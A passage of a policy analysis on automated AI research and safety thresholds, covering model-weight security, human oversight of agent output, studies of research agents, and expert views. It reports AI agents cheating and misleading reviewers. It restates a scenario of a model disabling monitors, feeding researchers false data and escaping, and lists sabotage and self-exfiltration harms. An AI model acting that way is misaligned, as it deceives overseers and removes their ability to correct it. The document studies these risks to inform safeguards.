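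People can also gain unauthorized access to models through suppliers. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model was exposed for roughly two weeks, though nobody took its weights.

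A model can still be stolen if its developer keeps it private. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If someone stole one of these, the public might face a model that no outsider had examined.

Work on the highest security level is at an early stage. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for AI data centres that might withstand a top-priority attack by the most capable states. Companies still have to build data centres that meet those requirements.

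### Security under existing misuse categories

A defender of the duplication argument can reply that misuse categories already require security. This reply is strong under Anthropic's current policy, which recommends roughly level 4 security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. If a model met both that threshold and the research threshold, the research threshold would not raise the recommended level. But a model might meet the research threshold first, and Anthropic thinks current models are probably strongest at AI research.

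The reply fails for Google DeepMind. If the company deleted its research thresholds, the highest security level it recommended would be 2+, so it could protect a fully automated researcher against criminals but not against leading states.

The two kinds of danger also call for different security. In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, partly because the biological threats it was considering involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Those people would more likely get access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. That reasoning works for a model that helps many would-be terrorists, but less well for an automated researcher, because one theft by one government could be enough to create the danger.

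A developer could write a new misuse category for models that would help a thief build stronger AI. But applying it would require measuring how well the developer's models do AI research, so the category would be the automation threshold under another name. Tracking misalignment would not replace that measurement. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth, for example, requires adequate security but has no recommended RAND level. The objection therefore does not remove the need for a research threshold, even if that threshold does not need its own section in a framework.

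### Whether aligned AI could speed up defence

If aligned models can do AI research, they can probably do security research too, so defence might also speed up. Anthropic's comparison of its automated search for jailbreaks with its bug bounty programme offers some evidence for this. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system matched the best human attack once and beat it 23 times. It took one or two days, while the people had weeks or months.

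Finding ways past a filter is different from protecting a data centre, but AI could also search a developer's code for flaws, repair them and watch for unusual activity. The developer would have an advantage because it could use its newest model on its own code before anyone else had one as good.

However, attackers will also have AI, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects it to strengthen those who lack a state's resources. Anthropic's August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, warns that models are improving faster than defences. It adds that new data centres give attackers more places to break in, and that blocking other ways to copy a model's abilities makes stealing its weights more attractive.

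Some defensive work also cannot go much faster. Suppose models advance at twice their former pace, and half of the 24-month programme is software while the other half is construction and new hardware, which must come afterwards. If AI doubles the speed of the software work, the programme takes 18 months, and models advance as much as they would have in 36 months at the former pace. If AI does the software work instantly, the programme still takes 12 months, and models advance by the equivalent of 24 months, the same as under the original plan. If models advance at five times the former pace, that figure rises to 60 months even with instant software work.

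Aligned AI could therefore close much of the gap in software if the company assigned enough of its AI workforce to security. It would help less with securing buildings and chip supplies or vetting staff. A company that wants those measures ready in time has to start on them before its models can do most of the research.

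## Human oversight of research done by aligned models

People can lose oversight of AI research in two ways. A misaligned model might evade them, for example by hiding a failed experiment or switching off a monitor, and a developer that tracks misalignment should look for this. But people might also fail to keep up with models that hide nothing. If a thousand agents each file an accurate report every hour and the staff can read only fifty of them, nobody at the company will know most of what the agents have found or what to ask them about it, even though the agents would answer any question honestly.

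The residual risk includes only people's failure to keep up with the research. The danger of that failure depends on how much of the research people need to understand and on what goes wrong when they don't understand it.

### How much there would be to read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much more AI agents doing research could write than people could read. In his scenario, 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or 864 billion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average about 86 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

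Several of Lermen's assumptions raise his estimate of how much the agents write. He takes their speed from Nvidia's figure for its Blackwell chips running one particular model, but a company with thousands of agents might run each of them more slowly to save money. He also assumes that the computing power never sits idle, and he counts each token as a whole word, although tokens are usually shorter. But the gap is so large that if the agents ran at a tenth of the speed and spent half their time waiting, they would still write 500 times as much as the people could read.

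The most important assumption is that people would have to read everything. Much of an agent's output is working notes, written as it tries a line of code, reads the error message and tries again. People may not need to read these, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't read her staff's scrap paper. If only 1% of the output needed reading, that would still be 100 times as much as people could read. They could just keep up if the share were 0.01%.

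One part in 10,000 might be enough to summarize the work. An agent that wrote a 2,000-word report for every 20 million tokens of work would produce one about every five and a half hours, and 1,000 people could read all the reports if they did nothing else. But checking a report takes much longer than reading it. If it took ten times as long, the same people could check only one report from each agent about every two days.

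Somebody also has to choose which part of the work people see. If AI systems write the summaries, people depend on those systems to recognise what is important. People could instead inspect a random sample. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how many random audits it would take to find a project that the responsible staff don't understand. If staff don't understand a quarter of the projects, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If they don't understand 5%, it takes 90 audits. By the same formula, it would take about 4,600 if they didn't understand one in a thousand. Sampling can therefore reveal a general decline in understanding, but it would probably miss a single bad result on which an important safety decision depended.

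Lermen calls the risks of automated research novel, which seems to contradict the duplication argument. He points to the volume of output, to AI progress that speeds itself up, and to automation helping capabilities more than alignment because capability gains are easier to score. None of these risks requires the model to be misaligned at the start.

The illustrative scenario in his paper nevertheless ends in an "unrecoverable alignment failure". Heavily compressed summaries leave researchers unaware of how capable their system has become, and their alignment methods give it only a shallow appearance of good values. The system then disables its monitors, feeds the researchers false data and acquires money and computers elsewhere. This partly supports the duplication argument, because a misaligned model does the damage. In this scenario, people who fall behind lose the chance to notice the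 misalignment in time. To show that losing oversight is dangerous in its own right, a critic needs cases in which the models stay aligned and something still goes badly wrong.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies have already had to decide how much AI work to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting, or "merging", them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

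The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, so other changes at the company may explain some of the doubling.

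The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, and the company moved much of the checking to AI:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

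Over the same period, the share of changes that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that it later undid. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, even though people read much less of the code.

But these measures would miss many kinds of damage. The merge rate means less once approval becomes easier to get, and a developer reverts a change only after someone notices a fault. He and colleagues point out that their figures do not capture outages, undetected defects or code that is hard to maintain. Commercial software also has customers who complain when it fails, whereas a flaw in a test for deceptive models might draw no complaints until a developer had relied on the test.

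The figures also look more like overload than complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually gets things right. Lermen expects complacency to undermine oversight even if people have time to read everything. At this company, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers did as much careful work as before and let the rest through.

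Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that developers with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. However, people who do review AI work don't seem to approve it automatically. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people. A study by He and colleagues similarly found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable changes by the same developer.

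Reviewers may still examine each line less closely. Bodkin and colleagues analysed code from 224 organisations and found that by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. AI probably helped write some of those changes without leaving a trace, but the similar fall in both groups again suggests that reviewers have too much code to read, whether or not AI helped write it.

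People might also lose the skill to check research done by models. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI while learning a new code library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that his colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. That is one person's impression, but it concerns the kind of company where losing oversight would matter most.

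### Honest mistakes in AI research

A research conclusion can be wrong without any visible fault, unlike code that fails to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

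Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

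One agent had to find a way to detect when a model's inputs in use differ from its training data. It tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the model's inner workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Their helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught each case. The errors that reached the final papers came mostly from poor judgement about what the evidence could support.

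An honest mistake of this kind could be serious in safety research. An agent might look for hidden goals in a new model, run six tests, find nothing, and sincerely but wrongly report that the model has none. Testing the agent's own goals would reveal no problem, because the mistake comes from limited capability rather than an attempt to mislead anyone.

The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process, and they found many of the faults that human experts later raised, including the weakness of an argument based on six failed attempts. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The human experts knew which faults mattered, but their review required deep knowledge of the question and a lot of time, both of which become scarcer as a company hands its research to AI.

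Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failings. Later models will probably make fewer such mistakes. Whether that makes people safer depends on whether the remaining mistakes are also harder to spot.

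### How aligned models could improve oversight

Models that do good research could also do good safety research. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests, to fix in small open models. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on several standard tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

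Their best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person, so a developer could afford many attempts.

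In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. A somewhat weaker model might therefore help keep its successors aligned rather than pass its faults on to them.

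The study also made the agents' work easier to follow. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a separate AI monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. The agent could not change the explanation after seeing the result. A developer could apply the same rule to all automated research and assign several agents to rerun experiments and look for mistakes in each important result. If the models were aligned, the staff could also ask them which of the week's decisions the staff would be most likely to object to, and expect an honest answer.

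This is a strong reason to think that aligned models would shrink the oversight problem they create, but the evidence so far covers only faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when there is no test for a new or rare fault. They also warn that some faults may appear only over days of work, and that alignment could therefore progress more slowly than capability.

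The agents were not perfectly aligned either. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed behaviour that it failed to recognise as wrong in either role.

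### Whether unread work by aligned models is harmless

If the models are aligned, perhaps nobody needs to read their work. People already depend on things they never inspect. Few programmers read the machine code their compilers produce, and they would probably introduce errors if they tried to correct it by hand. Once AI models are better than people at research, human review might only add delay.

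Comparing a research agent to a compiler works for well-defined tasks that people have tested for years. But a compiler translates what a programmer wrote, while a research agent also decides what to try, what counts as success and when to stop. It can make these decisions badly even if it has good intentions.

**Shared errors.** A thousand copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, whereas a thousand human researchers have different training and habits, so one of them may notice what the others missed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that such shared errors could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is secretly working against its developer. It gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe, but all rely on the same theory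 of how models behave.

As an invented example, if each of ten papers had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depended on the same theory, and that theory had a 5% chance of being false, the chance would be at least one in twenty. Reading every paper might not reveal the problem, since each could be sound apart from the shared theory, so somebody also has to check what the papers have in common.

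Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI might also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before that happens.

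**Ambiguous instructions.** Suppose a manager asks for a model that reaches the same scores at lower cost. Lermen notes that agents pursuing efficiency might adopt methods in which a model reasons in numbers instead of readable text. The agents would have done what the manager asked, but people could no longer follow the new model's reasoning. A well-aligned agent might realise that the manager would object, and ask first. But if each of 10,000 agents asked one question a day, a staff of 1,000 would have to answer ten questions each, and the agents would still raise only the ambiguities they noticed.

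Agents can also lose track of clear instructions. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues exceeded the conference's page limit and ignored rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach. One planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its method after five. Some developers would call this misalignment, and others would call it a weakness in handling long tasks. Either way, the developer finds out only if someone compares the work with the instructions.

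A year of good work by one model is a sensible reason to check that model less, but a weaker reason to trust its successor, which may have different abilities and faults. A company that has cut its review staff because the old model was reliable may have nobody left who can examine the new one. Clear responsibility helps counter this complacency. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system more carefully.

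Even flawless research can leave people with less control. AI agents might find, through sound experiments, that adding biology papers to the training data improves a model's scientific reasoning. The company would then have a model that knows far more about viruses, although nobody there decided to build one. An executive may have approved the final training plan, but that gives him little control if he did not understand what the plan would do. Similar choices arise about how much privacy to give up for safety, or how much risk to accept for speed. Better research cannot settle these questions, and people may want to decide them even if a model would choose sensibly.

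To keep approval meaningful, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research and call in the people responsible, at short notice, to explain its design, results and failures without AI help. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that fully. If the team could not explain the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until the team could. Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company, and a company racing its competitors might weaken them. The audits would also limit the pace of research, which is part of their purpose.

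More basically, the objection assumes that the models are aligned, but people need oversight to find out whether they are. Models that write and run their own alignment tests could produce the same reassuring report whether they were aligned or deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents supplies the evidence that the next is safe. It relies on people being able to trust the first generation and on the evidence staying good enough at every later step.

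This argument strongly supports oversight but does little to rebut the duplication argument. People need to read the research to detect misaligned models, so a thorough misalignment category could require them to do so. That category would also partly cover shared errors, because one of the worst things they could cause is the release of a misaligned model. If shared errors instead hide a model's ability to help with weapons, a weapons category might apply. The remaining risks are narrower than they appear from Lermen's figures. They are mainly important decisions that nobody knowingly made, and mistakes that spread through a company's research and safeguards before its staff or tests can catch them.

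To track that danger, a developer would have to measure how much of its research people still understand. Neither a test for hidden goals nor a typical automation threshold measures this. The company that He and colleagues studied lost a large part of its human review while its engineers were using ordinary coding tools, which were far from able to replace a research team. Reaching an automation threshold would at least warn a developer that much more unread work was coming, but its staff could lose track of the research long before then.

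## What researchers name as the danger of automated AI research

Few researchers who call automated AI research dangerous give misalignment as the only reason. The worry common to interviews from 2025, an expert workshop and two policy papers from 2026 is that progress would be too fast for society to adapt to. None of these sources covers whether automated research would still be dangerous if the models were aligned, so the answer has to be inferred from the reasons people gave.

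### Reasons researchers gave in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of them had published relevant research, such as work on self-improving AI, and eight had links to conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, some of them made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team also asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

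Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release models that could do this, what the risks were, and how to reduce them. Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

The most common concern, raised in 18 of the 25 interviews, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, while laws and institutions lagged behind. At least ten participants must have raised both concerns, since the two counts add up to 35. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, the loss of jobs or human relevance in six, and commercial pressure to use the new abilities quickly in three.

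Misalignment is not one of these five categories. Participants may still have had it in mind, since those who think automated research worsens every risk presumably include misalignment, and those who fear losing control may be thinking of models that resist it. But a researcher who thought misaligned successors were the only danger would probably have said so more directly.

The most common reason given for concern is that automated research speeds up other dangers, which also gives the duplication argument some support. If that is the only reason it is dangerous, a defender of the argument could say that the automated research category duplicates all the others combined. This claim is broader than saying that the category duplicates the tracking of misalignment risk, and it again depends on developers' other tests keeping up with the research.

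The interview questions may have encouraged this answer. Interviewers asked what risks participants saw arising from automated research, and whether they saw it "significantly amplifying other risks". They didn't ask participants to rank or weigh the dangers, so someone who mentioned concentration of power might still think misalignment accounts for nearly all of the risk.

The counts are also rough. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude classified participants' overall positions, including how serious they thought the risk was. According to the abstract, participants most often raised concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors, but the detailed results list concentration of power in only six interviews, which is the safer figure to use.

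The worry about secrecy has more support. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government. The main reasons given for secrecy were to avoid helping competitors (12 interviews) and to save scarce computing power for research (10 interviews). Participants who expected secrecy were more likely to worry about the lack of outside scrutiny, a problem that would remain even if the hidden models were aligned.

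### Disagreement between company and academic researchers

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing models. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, but only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

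Each group had an explanation for the other's view. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out false. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave academia to join them.

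The two groups disagreed about whether AI research would speed itself up, but Field and colleagues report no similar disagreement about what would go wrong if it did. The participants who worried least were mostly academics, and they often cited technical obstacles such as limited computing power. This is consistent with a danger that depends on speed, though slower progress would also leave more time to catch a misaligned model.

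Not all participants who thought automated research was dangerous wanted a threshold for it. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. A forecaster pointed out that a limit precise enough to measure, such as a test score, tends to become a worse measure of the danger it stands for. Others feared that a limit would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI was doing. The interviews therefore give stronger support to the claim that automated research brings dangers besides misalignment than to the claim that an automation threshold is the right response.

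### Dangers from automation and dangers from speed

The paper on minimum safeguards by Clymer and colleagues grew out of a two-day workshop organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. The paper's authors include researchers at Chinese universities and laboratories. The workshop's 20 participants came from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking in several countries, and they generally agreed on how automated research could cause harm.

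They divided the risks in two. Some come from handing the work to AI, which weakens human oversight whether or not progress speeds up. Others come from a rapid gain in dangerous capabilities. Each group of risks has its own threshold:

- **Most research is automated.** A company reaches this threshold when giving up its AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.
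- **Dangerous capabilities can improve rapidly.** AI agents reach this threshold when they could quickly, for example within a year, develop the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

Clymer and colleagues say that by the time most research is automated, developers should understand every detail of training and testing that matters for safety, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. By the time dangerous capabilities can improve rapidly, they say, developers should tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to stop outsiders, insiders and AI systems from stealing critical software. They describe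 the thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers, because most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

The harms they list can be sorted by whether a model has to be misaligned to cause them:

| Harm | Source of the risk | Does it need a misaligned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents put dangerous goals or knowledge into training data | Automation | Yes |
| Agents falsify safety experiments or insert bugs | Automation | Yes |
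| Agents deliberately fail to report harmful behaviour in other models | Automation | Yes |
| Agents use the company's chips for unauthorised research | Automation | Usually, though a rogue employee could direct them |
| Agents secretly take over development servers | Automation | Usually, though a rogue employee could direct them |
| Governments learn about new dangers too late | Speed | No |
| Developers cannot test new safeguards in time | Speed | No |
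| A model copies itself out of the company and keeps improving | Speed | Yes |
| Someone steals a model and uses it to build stronger ones | Speed | No |

Misaligned models cause most of these harms, but the count means little, because Clymer and colleagues could have listed the three kinds of sabotage as one. The difference between the harms from automation and the harms from speed is more informative. All five harms from automation involve a misaligned model or a rogue employee, while three of the four harms from speed can happen without either. The duplication argument is therefore fairly strong against a threshold based on how much of the research AI does, but weak against one based on how fast capabilities improve.

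However, the list leaves out concentration of power, which automation could cause even without a misaligned model. Clymer and colleagues mention it only as a reason the spread of AI might sometimes be good. If they had included it among the harms from automation, the pattern would be less clear.

They also call rapid self-improvement speculative and accept that AI may never reach the threshold for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how quickly it could happen. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

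Their estimate depends on two opposing effects. Better AI enlarges the automated research workforce, but the remaining ideas become harder to find. They write *λ* for how strongly progress responds to more research effort and *β* for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

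Estimates from past data, averaged over three fields of AI research, put *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. In the model, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to quality raised to the power *λ* − *β*, or 0.39. Each doubling of quality therefore makes growth about 2^0.39 = 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

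This calculation shows what could follow from full automation if there were no other obstacles, such as limits on computing power and data. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the range the underlying study considers 90% likely includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. If *r* is below 1, the dangers that depend on rapid progress would shrink, but a company could still hand most of its research to AI and lose track of that research.

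### Dangers named in the policy papers

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assessed the letter in August in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which names three main risks: new capabilities that defenders cannot counter in time, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors give almost the same list, although their first category is broader and includes disruption to jobs.

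Misalignment appears mainly under loss of control. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems, and that misaligned models could then corrupt their successors or escape containment. The worst outcome they name, human extinction, belongs to this category. A defender of the duplication argument could fairly say that the three dangers listed are not necessarily equally serious. However, Fist and colleagues describe the corruption of successors as one of the more speculative risks.

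The danger from new capabilities would remain even if the models were aligned. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. They are more hopeful about hacking, where AI could speed up defence as much as attack.

They are concerned about the power of states as well as companies. A country might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might threaten to strike first. Fist and colleagues focus on the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else. They call the risk from this gap speculative but point to companies that have abused an advantage before, such as the United Fruit Company, which they say orchestrated a coup in Guatemala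 in the 1950s.

The remedies also address more than misalignment. Fist and colleagues interpret "pacing" as a conditional plan in which the government and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into making existing AI more widely available. Wider availability would narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else, but it would not correct a misaligned model.

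Fist and colleagues suggest possible thresholds for hacking, biological weapons, misalignment and the pace of improvement. This is limited support for separate categories, because they offer the thresholds only as illustrations and present a threshold for pace as an alternative to thresholds for particular risks. They do not say that a framework needs both.

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want governments to collect figures on how much research AI does and how fast AI progresses. They also want citizens to have AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. A government would need these measures even if it were certain every model was aligned. The researchers acknowledge that all three dangers are uncertain, because physical experiments and supply chains could slow progress, AI could speed up safety research, and the spread of AI could preserve checks on power.

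*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover as one of ten areas of concern, alongside others such as destructive technologies and concentration of power. A defender could still reply that alignment comes first, because aligned AI could then solve the other problems. The paper considers which challenges people could leave to an aligned superintelligence, and the exceptions it discusses include challenges that arise early and opportunities that close before such help is available. For example, if a small group seized power while aligned AI was still being developed, later systems might answer to that group.

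The similarity of these lists is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the same people helped to write them. Sören Mindermann co-wrote both the workshop paper and the paper with Hinton and Bengio. Alan Chan, first author of the paper with Hinton and Bengio, also contributed to the workshop. Tom Davidson co-wrote that paper and *AI-Enabled Coups*, which it cites on concentration of power. Saif Khan co-wrote the Institute for Progress proposal and helped to organise or draft *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on another expert workshop. The proposal cites that report for its classification of oversight risks.

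The interviews come closest to an independent check, although they also relied partly on personal networks. They give much stronger support to the worry that society will fall behind than to the worry about concentration of power.

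## What the developers' measurements and incidents of 2026 show

Anthropic publishes separate ratings for misalignment risk and automated research, and in 2026 they moved separately. In August it raised its misalignment rating and left its automated research rating unchanged. In November it declared its research threshold met, while its misalignment rating had not changed since the summer. If both ratings tracked the same danger, they should have risen and fallen together, so a developer that dropped either one would have lost information. The events of 2026 give much less evidence on whether automated research would be dangerous with aligned models.

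### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in September that the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Counting code gives a higher figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code and that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. The two figures are compatible because Claude can write all the code for an experiment without leading the research, for example when a researcher chooses the experiment and interprets the results herself.

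OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is closer to OpenAI's High threshold, which describes a good engineering assistant for every researcher, than to its Critical threshold, which describes a superhuman scientist. OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays of agent work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

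### Whether progress has doubled

A doubling in the pace of progress can also meet Anthropic's threshold, and estimates of that pace rose gradually towards this level during the year. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In September, it reported no sustained doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a factor of at least 1.5.

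The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

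In METR's main calculation, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models in METR's data. Other choices affect METR's estimate more. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

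METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. An AI contribution of that size could still satisfy Anthropic's policy, which requires the overall pace to double but only requires that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling.

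Some Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls in October, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The benchmark data do not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

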